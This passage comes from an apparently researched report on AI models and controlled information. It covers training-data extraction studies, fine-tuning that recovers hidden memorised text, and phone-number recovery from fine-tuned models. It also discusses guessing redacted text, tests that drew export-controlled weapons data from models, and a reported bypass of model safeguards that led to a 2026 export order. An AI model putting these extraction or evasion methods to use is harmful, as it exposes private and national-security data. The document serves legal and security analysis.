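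Liu and colleagues also compared two published versions of Llama 3.1 405B. On their measure, the base version, before post-training, reproduced up to 92% of a book. The finished version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. These percentages are probably inflated for the reasons Cooper gives, but the drop after post-training and the rise after fine-tuning suggest that post-training had mostly hidden the text rather than removed it. A developer who tests only the finished model before releasing its weights could therefore get a reassuring result that a few hours of fine-tuning would overturn.

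An outsider would struggle to use this method on a secret document, because the researchers wrote their summaries from the books they were trying to recover.

### Accidental and deliberate disclosure

What a person can get out of a model depends heavily on how much they already know. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, McGregor and Judd, 2025) distinguishes unintentional disclosure, in which a user receives sensitive training data without looking for it, from malicious disclosure, in which an attacker who knows part of the data tries to get the rest.

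Researchers tested two versions of a small OLMo model, each trained on a different release of the same public dataset. They first searched the code in each release for email addresses, phone numbers and access keys. To test for unintentional disclosure, they gave the models 7,973 ordinary programming and maths tasks and checked the answers for any of these items. To imitate an attacker, they wrote 9,711 prompts using code from the training data with the sensitive item removed. An attempt counted as successful only if the model supplied the exact missing item.

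On a single try, the models disclosed something in at most 0.05% of the ordinary tasks and 0.63% of the attacks. With ten tries at each prompt, the newer model did so in 0.1% of the ordinary tasks and 2.41% of the attacks, while the older model did so in 0.54% of the ordinary tasks and somewhat fewer of the attacks than the newer one. None of the ordinary tasks produced an access key.

The newer dataset had 65% fewer files containing keys, yet the newer model disclosed keys more often than the older one under the most effective type of prompt. Each of these comparisons rests on at most a few dozen successful extractions, so they may not hold for other models. But they suggest that a developer can remove most of the sensitive items from a dataset without making the rest less likely to leak.

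A rate of 0.05% would still mean 500 disclosures per million requests. If the text came from a restricted document, most recipients would probably not recognise it. A student who asked for help with a program and got a line from a missile manual might assume it was a mistake and delete it.

An attacker is more likely to know how to use the answer, and may already have a good prompt. Governments often publish documents with the secret paragraphs blacked out. If a complete copy had leaked into a model's training data, the published paragraphs would be an obvious prompt for extracting the missing ones. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this with a real classified document, and it would work only if the model had memorised that document.

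### What this implies for controlled documents

All these experiments used books, encyclopedia articles, code and similar material, so any estimate for controlled documents is an inference. That estimate depends heavily on how the documents got into the training data.

A restricted drawing or memo that a web crawler picked up by accident might appear once among trillions of tokens, and the evidence on repetition suggests that a general-purpose model would be unlikely to reproduce it. Even OLMo 2's rate for Wikipedia, which other websites copy widely, was under 3%. The leaked diplomatic cables are a partial exception, because newspapers and other websites have repeated some of them many times. However, the passages a model is most likely to have memorised are those that were already the most widely published.

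A model can reproduce a passage that appeared only once in its training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) used a benchmark of passages that each appeared once in GPT-Neo's training data. A version of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights completed about half of them correctly, and a related model with 6 billion weights completed about 70%. The benchmark's designers had picked passages that were fairly easy to extract, so these rates are not a good estimate for a typical document.

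The risk is much higher when someone fine-tunes a small model on a sensitive archive, because each document makes up a far larger share of the training data and there may be no other text to dilute it. Al Sahili and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They used 14,500 general emails and 2,000 others that contained phone numbers. They then gave each model the text that came before a phone number and checked whether it produced the right digits.

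Llama recovered 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once in the fine-tuning data, and Qwen recovered 44.8%. For numbers that appeared five times, Llama recovered 73.6% and Qwen 94.4%. The Enron emails have been public for about two decades, so the models may have seen some of them in their original training, which would inflate the results. Even half these rates would be far above any in the tests on ordinary Wikipedia text.

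A well-meaning defence contractor could create a similar situation. It might fine-tune a small model on years of repair reports so that technicians could ask it questions, then later publish the weights because the model seemed useful to others. A former employee who remembered how a report began could try to recover the rest from the model. The model's small size would offer little protection, since the two models in the Enron experiment were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

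The former employee would still have to work out which answers were real. A model that has not retained a number will usually produce a plausible one, and nothing in the text will show that it is invented. On the benchmark of easy passages, Al Sahili and colleagues found that nearly half of the best guesses were wrong. The probabilities a model assigns to its output help somewhat. When the researchers compared correct and incorrect phone numbers from the fine-tuned models, the correct one had the higher probability about 91% of the time. That is good enough to sort a long list of guesses, but an engineer would want more certainty before relying on a single measurement.

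Attackers can easily check a phone number by calling it. A foreign intelligence service might be able to check a missile specification against its own sources or in a laboratory, but this takes time, and a convincing fabrication could mislead its engineers. Others who buy or steal such information would usually have no way to check it.

Outside researchers looking for leaks face the same difficulty. Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2022 that a proper audit probably requires prompts taken from the training data, because much of what a model has memorised appears only after a long and specific prompt. An auditor checking for a classified document would therefore need access to it. Even then, if the model produced a correct figure from the document, that would not prove the document was in the training data, since a capable model might have worked the figure out from public sources.

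## Can a model produce controlled information that no document gave it?

People worked out secret figures from public sources long before language models existed. The physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) cited the calculation as evidence that a knowledgeable and very persistent person can learn a secret without seeing any classified document.

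Classification law treats this as compilation, the combining of harmless items into something sensitive. The nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) had a section on "classification by association or compilation". The term covers both putting facts together and working out new ones from them. A catering contract and a road closure notice may together be enough to reveal a troop movement, but Taylor also had to do some physics. A language model can help with both activities because it is trained on more text than anyone could read and can also calculate and reason.

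### The mosaic theory

Lawyers often call the same idea the mosaic theory. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers it uncontroversial as a description, because insignificant facts can become significant in combination. It becomes controversial when governments use it as an argument, for example to justify withholding documents they would otherwise release, silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak, or collecting information that citizens would otherwise keep to themselves.

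The argument is open to abuse because it is hard to rebut. Almost any fact could be part of some larger picture, and an official who withholds it can say that describing the picture would give it away. A judge then has little to rely on except the official's word.

AI has revived this argument. Melanie Simmons, a statistician at the US immigration enforcement agency, wrote a graduate thesis on the risk that AI could combine separate answers to freedom-of-information requests and reveal something sensitive. Requesters don't have to say why they want a document, so one person could file many requests over several years and combine the results. According to Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, Simmons recommends that agencies use AI themselves to check for such combinations before releasing anything. This fairly modest proposal would at least require an agency to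 find an actual combination before withholding anything. But an agency could also use her reasoning to refuse a mundane request because some future model might find a use for the answer, and nobody could prove the agency wrong.

### A student and a magazine

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. He called himself a below-average physics student and argued that if he could do it, almost any intelligent person could, so the government needed to guard plutonium more carefully. Zhang and Henderson report in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his work, which made it illegal to distribute. Nobody built the bomb, so the design was never proven to work.

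The better-known case began on 27 February 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Energy Department an article about the hydrogen bomb and asked it to check the technical details. The writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and department employees, and said all his information came from unclassified sources. The department replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined, and the government sued to stop publication.

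Government lawyers conceded that some of the information was already public, but argued that the danger came from explaining certain concepts together for the first time. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, supported them with a sworn statement that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew the design Morland described.

Warren offered the two sides mediation, and when that came to nothing he issued an injunction on 26 March, which he believed was the first of its kind in American history. He did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because that takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage the freedom of the press, though a later court could put that right,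 while wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war.

The case is not a pure example of compilation, because Warren found that the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources. Those sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but none correctly described the type that the United States used. Warren also credited Morland with skill in recognising which facts mattered, asking the right questions and making good guesses. The case matters to the debate about AI mainly because a capable model could supply some of that skill to people who lack it.

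The injunction did not protect the secret for long. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and identified published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper published that letter too. The government abandoned the case, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine ran Morland's article in November.

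### The born-secret doctrine

The government could act against Phillips and Morland, even though they were private citizens writing down their own conclusions, because of the born-secret doctrine. As traditionally read, the doctrine makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment someone thinks of it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* notes that the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that have set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

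In the 1960s the government asked two young physicists to try to design a nuclear weapon from public sources, to see how easily another country could do the same. It gave them security clearances before they started, because the law would treat their own ideas as secret.

The Energy Department has since moved away from the doctrine. An article in the DOE Office of Classification's *From the Director's Office* (2006), subtitled "The Phrase that Won't Die", says "born classified" was useful in the early years, when scientists were producing new nuclear information quickly. The department later declassified many subjects and wrote detailed guides to the rest, so it rarely comes across new information that the guides don't cover. Under the 2006 procedure, the office's director had 90 days to decide whether such information was classified, and staff had to protect it in the meantime. The article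 concludes that "may be classified upon review" has replaced "born classified".

The current regulation also sets a stricter test than the Act's definition alone. Under the eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, new information must fit the definition, and its unauthorised release must be reasonably likely to cause undue risk to the country's defence and security. Another eCFR provision lets the director classify new information on subjects the department has already declassified, unless that information has already spread widely in the open literature.

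These rules would help a defendant who published information before any official ruled on it. They don't remove the doctrine entirely, because Congress has kept the definition in the Act and a department cannot repeal a statute by regulation or in a newsletter. A prosecutor could still argue that the information was secret all along.

### Could weights be Restricted Data?

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, who study AI and law at Princeton, argue that the doctrine could apply to AI models. They say an answer that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be Restricted Data even if the model put it together from public sources, as the government said Morland had partly done. They argue that if training embeds such information in a form the public can retrieve, the weights, or at least the part that holds it, may also be secret from that moment. They think a closed model might avoid this because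 its operator can filter the answers, so only particular answers would be secret. Filters are very hard to enforce on a model that people run on their own machines.

The wording of the law gives them some support. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to anyone who passes on a document, plan, "model", instrument or other item "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". Congress presumably meant a physical model, but a file of weights could arguably incorporate Restricted Data too. The government could also act before a release because, as Zhang and Henderson point out, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to violate the Act.

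Much depends on what counts as retrieving information. Memorised text is the simpler case, though a model can assign a memorised passage so low a probability that nobody will ever extract it. It is harder to say that a model contains an answer it would have to work out, because that answer may not exist anywhere in the weights until someone asks the question. If the ability to derive a secret were enough to make something Restricted Data, Phillips himself would have qualified once he had learned enough physics.

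Export law has dealt with a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, and a computer turns it into object code, which is almost unreadable. A skilled person can reconstruct the source code with a lot of work, yet the export rules for civilian technology exclude object code from their definition of a deemed export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review uses this to argue that something should not be controlled merely because someone could, with difficulty, extract controlled information from it. Nuclear law is separate, so a court would not have to follow the comparison. The comparison is also weaker if a model gives the answer to a single well-phrased question. Nobody has decided how many attempts, or how much further training, it can take to get information out of a model before that information no longer counts as retrievable. Zhang and Henderson want the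 government to set these thresholds.

Their distinction between open and closed models is also doubtful. The nuclear regulations define classified matter by what it contains or reveals, so locking papers in a safe does not make them unclassified. If a developer's weights contain Restricted Data, a filter on the model's answers may prevent disclosure without changing the status of the weights.

The government would also have to prove the developer's state of mind. The less demanding version of the offence, set out in FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*, carries up to ten years in prison and applies to people who have "reason to believe" that the data will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Zhang and Henderson think this may be easy to show. In their reading, Warren more or less assumed that the editors had reason to believe this once he had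 found the article dangerous. AI companies have also warned publicly about nuclear risks. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to models that pose real risks in this and related fields.

The editors of *The Progressive* had far more specific warnings than that. Before the lawsuit, officials had read the article, told the editors it contained Restricted Data and explained why publishing it would cause harm. A company that warns about AI models in general has not been told that a particular file contains a secret. It would be in a weaker position if its own tests had produced a convincing weapon design and it released the weights anyway, which gives developers an awkward incentive not to run such tests. The government also had an easier task in 1979 than it would have in a criminal trial, because a preliminary injunction requires only a reasonable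 likelihood of winning.

The case also has limited authority because Warren was a district judge, and other courts do not have to follow a district court's ruling. The appeal ended before any higher court considered whether the injunction was constitutional. The First Amendment Encyclopedia says that the opinion still provides a precedent, but Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that it is not binding. Later judges may find Warren's reasoning persuasive, especially about hydrogen bombs, but they could also distinguish a magazine article that described one weapon from a general-purpose model that most people download for other uses.

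The argument is therefore fairly strong for a model's answer that sets out a weapon design, and much weaker for weights from which someone might derive one. Phillips and Morland came into conflict with the law without AI, and Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the best approach. They suggest that if ordinary people gain access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps towards a weapon. Phillips would probably have agreed, since he wanted tighter control of plutonium.

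### What happened when testers asked

*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security, describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, a policy group, of whether models produce export-controlled information about weapons and other military items. The institute's staff questioned models from four leading American developers about several categories on the United States Munitions List, the list of items that the ITAR control. They worked with an expert who used to analyse for the State Department whether particular items fell under those rules. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

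The testers asked plain questions and did not use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They expect a determined adversary to obtain considerably more.

The institute's staff argue that the ITAR can cover such answers because the definition of technical data depends on what the information is for. A missile schematic is equally useful to its recipient whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. The Harvard Law Review essay mentions a similar suggestion by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, that individual AI answers might count as "technology" under the EAR. Both sets of rules exclude published information, but the institute's staff think a new synthesis may fall outside those exclusions.

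The institute presents its test as a proof of concept. Nobody manufactured anything to check whether the answers were accurate, which also matters legally because instructions that don't work are arguably not information "required" to make a weapon. A model counted as a positive result whether it succeeded in one category or all of them. The institute sensibly kept the categories secret to avoid giving others a guide to evading the rules, but this prevents other researchers from repeating the test.

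The article also does not explain how the testers established that an answer went beyond published material. A model might have worked out a design from general engineering knowledge or repeated a manual that someone had put online. Either could be a problem for the developer, but only the first would show that a model can produce controlled information that no document gave it.

The institute left open-weight models out of its analysis, and no comparable public test of them seems to exist. A similar result would not be surprising, because developers also train these models on large amounts of public text, and users can remove the models' refusals. But a smaller open model might give vaguer answers or make more mistakes.

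Export controls may discourage this kind of research. An article in Lawfare describes the problem in biology, where many leading experts are citizens of Canada, Britain or European Union countries, so the deemed export rule can hinder sharing certain information with them. Testers who want to know whether a model can describe a controlled weapon would have the same difficulty, since a successful test produces the information they are not allowed to share.

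### Secrets that reasoning can and cannot reach

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that models could reveal nuclear secrets at all, because she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. She was responding to Anthropic, which has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models and to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. Khlaaf argues that if the company's model Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to stop, and she considers the company's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon to be security theatre.

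Phillips is an obvious counterexample, because nobody had given him any secrets either. The institute's staff argue more generally that a model can connect scattered public facts, or reason beyond them, and arrive at controlled information that none of its sources contained.

How well this reply works depends on the kind of secret. Warren's opinion describes a mistake from the late 1930s, when French physicists studying nuclear chain reactions did not fully account for the fact that neutrons from one fission could cause further fissions. No nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year, although correcting it required no secret knowledge. A capable model might find an error like that. But when American physicists withheld their carbon measurement in 1940, German scientists could not have corrected their own wrong figure by reasoning from published work, because someone had to repeat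 the experiment properly.

The hydrogen bomb was somewhere in between. A model trained on everything public in 1979 might have listed several possible designs, including the right one, but it could not have been sure which one the United States used. A country with good laboratories could then have investigated each design, but the list would have been much less useful to a person without a laboratory.

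Khlaaf's objection is therefore strong for facts that someone chose or measured, such as the name of an informant, a radio frequency or the result of a weapons test. A model can sometimes infer these from clues, but it cannot derive them from general principles. Her objection is weaker for engineering information, because engineers solve many design problems with methods from any good textbook. Much of what the ITAR control is of this kind, which may be why the institute got results so easily.

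She also assumes that the training data contained no secrets. That is hard for a developer to know, because web crawls can pick up leaked documents and people have posted diplomatic cables in public datasets.

### Guessing what is under the black boxes

Language models learn by predicting text, so they may be good at guessing the words that officials black out in released documents, even if no complete copy was in the training data. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024) warns that rival governments are probably already working on this. Klein once chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews intelligence programmes.

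The black boxes over redacted text provide clues. Suppose a report refers to "a meeting with the government of" followed by a box just wide enough for seven letters. That rules out most of the world's countries, and the surrounding paragraphs may rule out most of the others. A model might also pick up habits that a human analyst would miss. For example, officials may tend to use certain adjectives when they write about a particular classified technology.

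Klein suggests that an adversary could improve its guesses by fine-tuning a model on American intelligence documents. Russia and China may have many of these, including the files Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency, documents their spies have stolen, and declassified records. The most valuable material would be redacted and unredacted versions of the same document, because these pairs would teach the model what officials tend to hide. Such pairs exist whenever an agency releases a document a second time with fewer redactions.

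In this scenario the model contains no secret when the adversary downloads it. Klein notes that the adversary could start with an open model, although a government could also use its own. The adversary would get a tool from the open release and clues from American government publications and earlier leaks.

Klein gives no figures for how often a model would guess correctly and accepts that most guesses might be wrong. He argues that analysts could discard the wrong ones and that a few correct ones would justify the effort. But the analysts would need another source, such as an intercepted message or a spy, to confirm which guesses were correct. An intelligence service could still use a model's guess to decide where to look.

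Researchers could measure the danger directly. They could take documents that an agency first released with redactions and then released in full after a model's training ended, and count how many of the hidden words the model guesses correctly. They would also need to compare the results with those of experienced analysts, who have been studying redacted documents for decades. Klein urges the intelligence agencies to run similar tests before they release documents.

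Klein opposes large cuts in what the government publishes, because he thinks they would damage public trust too much. He would rather change how officials redact. Two Canadian oversight bodies replace secret passages with a short description in square brackets, such as "a specific document", so the gap no longer reveals the length of the original. Readers can't see the original page this way, and Klein recommends that the court or committee that wrote a report also write the descriptions, so that people can trust them. The method works only for new documents. Those already released with black boxes will stay in circulation, and analysts can run them through each new model.

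## Does publishing model weights break export control law?

Publishing the weights of a general-purpose AI model is usually legal in the United States. Export control law requires a licence to send certain technical information abroad, and people in almost any country can download a file from a public website, but both sets of US export rules exempt public information. The two sets define "public" differently, and a company that trained a model on weapons drawings would probably break the stricter set by posting the weights.

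### The two publication exclusions

The EAR, the Commerce Department's rules for items with both civilian and military uses, have the wider exclusion for published material. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology or software as "published", and therefore outside the EAR, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit, but other routes can also count. The exclusion even covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm submitted to a journal in the hope of publication.

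An ordinary open-weight release fits this wording well, since anyone can download the weights and pass them on. Weights that a developer gives only to vetted researchers, who promise not to share them, do not qualify. Licence terms can make the answer less clear. A ban on giving copies to competitors restricts dissemination, but a ban on using the model for surveillance doesn't obviously do so.

The Commerce Department has made two exceptions to the exclusion. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets further conditions. Files for making a firearm also stay under the EAR if someone posts them online in a form that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly. Neither exception mentions AI, but both show that the department can write a rule to keep control of something after publication.

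The ITAR, the State Department's rules for military items, exempt information in the "public domain". Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the definition, which covers information that has reached the public through one of eight channels. These include bookshops, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, and fundamental research at American universities. The list does not mention the internet. It includes public release "in any form", but only after the responsible government agency has approved it.

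A person who wants to post ITAR technical data online therefore has to get approval first, unless another channel for public release applies. A publisher might argue that a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face is a library from which the public can obtain documents. The argument isn't absurd, but accepting it would make the approval requirement almost meaningless, because nearly any website could call itself a library.

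The difference affects training data too. The Law Reform Institute's staff point out in Just Security that text from a public website may count as published under the EAR but still fall outside the ITAR's public domain. Stony Brook also warns that sending even public information to a country under American sanctions may require a licence. Nuclear weapons information has its own law, which these exclusions do not affect.

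### Publishing without permission

The EAR exclusion applies to unclassified information that is available to the public without restrictions, and its text does not specify who must have made it available. On a literal reading, turbine designs would no longer be subject to the EAR if an angry engineer posted them without his employer's permission, although the employer could still sue him. The exclusion does not cover leaked state secrets, because they remain classified.

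The State Department takes a stricter view of military data. In June 2015 the Department of State (2015) proposed new ITAR definitions. According to the text on Export Law Blog, technical data would not be in the public domain if it had been released without authorisation from the department's own trade controls office, the Pentagon's security review office, the contracting agency or another official with the power to approve it. The department said this requirement was "not new" and only made the existing rule more explicit.

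Export Law Blog called the requirement a Catch-22. Someone who finds a picture of a fighter jet online cannot know whether any of those officials approved it, so they cannot tell whether reposting it is legal. A developer who builds a dataset from a web crawl has the same problem with millions of files.

The department did not add the paragraph, and its place in the regulation is still marked "Reserved". The present text requires approval for only one of the eight channels, which supports the argument that a leaked manual in a public library is in the public domain. But the department never withdrew its claim that the requirement already existed. Its position seems stronger against the first publisher than against people who copy the material later, because the first publisher had information that was not yet public and needed permission to release it to foreigners.

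The European Union has an exemption much like the EAR's. Its 2021 dual-use regulation does not control technology or software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination other than copyright. A dispute in the Netherlands showed that the exemption may not protect the act of publishing. In 2012 the Dutch government insisted that the virologist Ron Fouchier needed an export licence to submit a paper on bird flu to an American journal. A Dutch court agreed in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question.

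### A model trained on missile drawings

Suppose an American company makes the small motors that move a guided missile's fins. It fine-tunes an open-weight model on several thousand unclassified drawings and assembly instructions so that its machinists can ask questions about them. An employee later posts the weights on a public site without asking the State Department for permission.

The drawings are clearly technical data, because the definition in the eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* gives drawings as an example. The definition's list is only of examples, so it could also cover information held in weights. The experiments with the Enron emails suggest that a model fine-tuned in this way would reproduce at least some of the dimensions.

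If the model completed an instruction with the correct tolerances, the company would struggle to argue that the weights contained no technical data. It would have a better case if the model had learned only how to lay out a drawing or choose a grade of steel, because the definition of technical data excludes general engineering principles. Neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department appears to have said how much a model must reproduce before its weights count as controlled.

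The definition of technical data includes software "directly related to defense articles", which arguably covers a model built to answer questions about a missile part. If a court agreed, the government would not have to get any drawings out of the model. The company would reply that weights are a list of numbers rather than software, and no court seems to have decided which they are.

Posting the weights would probably be an export. The ITAR definition, reproduced on the trade reference site CustomsMobile, covers sending a defence article out of the United States in any manner and releasing technical data to a foreign person inside the country. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56 Release* adds that a release can happen through a written exchange with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad. The company could argue that it only copied a file to a server in Virginia, but this defence would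 become very weak after the first foreign download, because the company had made the file available to anyone.

A company that sends a drawing to a known customer can find out whether the transfer needs a licence. The institute's staff explain that a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may not need one, while the same transfer to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. Both people can see a public posting, so the company needs approval for public release. Without that approval, the public-domain exclusion would probably not apply.

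The result might be different if the motors belonged to a civilian aircraft and the drawings came under the EAR. On a literal reading of the EAR, posting the weights on an open website would make their contents published information, which the regulations do not control. The Commerce Department might object that the information was still controlled when the company uploaded it. But the company has the stronger argument from the text, even if the civilian drawings would be just as useful to a foreign air force.

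#### Who is responsible

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" abroad. The ITAR do not explicitly define the term, but the institute's staff take it to mean whoever controls and carries out the export. They conclude that the developer of a closed model is the exporter of any controlled information in its answers, and they leave open-weight models aside.

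By the same reasoning, the company in the example is the obvious exporter, because it decided to release the weights to everyone. The employee's lack of permission would probably not help the company much, since employers are generally responsible for what their staff do at work. The site that hosts the file is a less obvious exporter, because it carries out each transfer but doesn't choose the contents, and it may store a very large number of models that nobody there has examined. Its legal position would be much worse if an official told it what the file contained and it left the file online.

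A foreign user who downloads the weights is the recipient rather than the exporter. An American who downloads them, trains them a little further and posts the new version has separately decided to release them, so the government could treat that person as an exporter too. An American who instead used the model to run a chatbot for foreign customers would be in the same position as the closed-model developer that the institute's staff describe. The original company would have no control over those customers, but it would remain responsible for its own posting.

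Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government doesn't have to prove that the company knew the drawings were controlled or intended to export them. The institute's staff argue that a developer doesn't automatically escape liability when a user tricks its closed model into giving controlled information. An honest mistake can still reduce the penalty, and criminal punishment requires a wilful violation.

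Under strict liability, one stray missile drawing in a web crawl could in principle make the developer of a general-purpose model an exporter. The government would still have to show that the weights contained the drawing's technical data, which would usually be hard because large models rarely reproduce a passage that appeared only once in their training data. A company that deliberately trained a small model on its own drawings faces a much greater risk.

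### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department tried to control the weights of the largest models directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly restricted the sale of advanced chips, but it also added model weights to the department's control list under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The "E" places weights in the list's technology group, not its software group, although the bureau also described AI models as software programs.

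The new entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to do this. The bureau used computation as a rough measure of a model's abilities and acknowledged that better measures might appear. It did not control models trained with less computation because companies had already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

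Anyone sending controlled weights to any other country needed a licence. The bureau exempted companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, if they met security conditions and did not send the weights to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It would normally refuse licences for most other destinations. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced on chips made with American technology. But it put no new restrictions on customers abroad who used a model over the internet while the weights stayed in a secure place.

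#### Why it exempted open weights

The entry did not apply to weights that a developer had "published", as the EAR define the word, whatever the model's size. The bureau said it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". For example, small research groups could use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built some of the best translation software on them.

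Because of the exemption, a developer who would have needed a licence to send the weights of a very large model to one customer in Brazil could have posted the same file publicly without one. The bureau's reasons justify this difference only if the strongest models stay closed. The bureau promised to watch for new risks from open models, but the exemption had no expiry date and no upper limit.

The rule also allowed people to fine-tune open models. The new version stayed uncontrolled if the added training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a second threshold, whichever was higher. The second threshold was the amount of computation a developer would need to train a model as capable as the best published one, according to widely used benchmarks, so it rose as open models improved. Closed models trained with less computation than that were exempt too, because nobody would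 have a reason to steal them when a better model was free.

Suppose that matching a new open model would take 4 × 10^26 operations. Closed models below that figure would no longer need a licence, including those well above the original threshold of 10^26. The allowance for fine-tuning would rise to a quarter of the new figure, or 10^26 operations.

A foreign company could have loosened the American control in this way by publishing a strong model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) places several Chinese models at or near the frontier. It also reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. That figure measures popularity rather than capability, and a model can be popular because it is cheap. But if open models trailed closed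 ones by only a few months, the rule would have controlled little more than the newest closed models.

#### What became of the rule

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but most exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lawyers describe the rule's status slightly differently. The essay says that the bureau rescinded it, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, says that the administration set up a policy of not enforcing it.

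This difference could matter because a press release does not repeal a regulation. An agency normally does that by publishing another rule in the Federal Register, and neither account describes that step. If the regulation was never formally repealed, a later administration could try to revive it. For now the government does not enforce it. This change did not affect developers of open-weight models, because the regulation had never applied to them.

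### The order against Fable and Mythos

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had kept the weights of both private. According to Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, including to foreign persons working for Anthropic in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

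Another American company had told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on the models. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

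Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a much milder account. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. The government had given it only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. The public record does not show who was right about the danger.

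The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public notice or comment. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

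Mayer Brown thinks the concern about foreign intelligence services has some factual basis, given the models' reported abilities. But the second ground concerns particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person. The worldwide ban also cut off a Canadian office worker whose use of Fable had nothing to do with spying.

On 26 June the department began to ease the restrictions by allowing certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the department had lifted the restrictions on both models after a review. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

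A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Because the restrictions have ended, the court may have nothing left to decide. If so, no judge will have ruled on whether the government had the authority to shut down two commercial models for more than two weeks.

### Is using a model an export?

The order depended on the theory that a foreign person who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Under the EAR, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. The essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, without ever seeing the weights, the design or the source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything.

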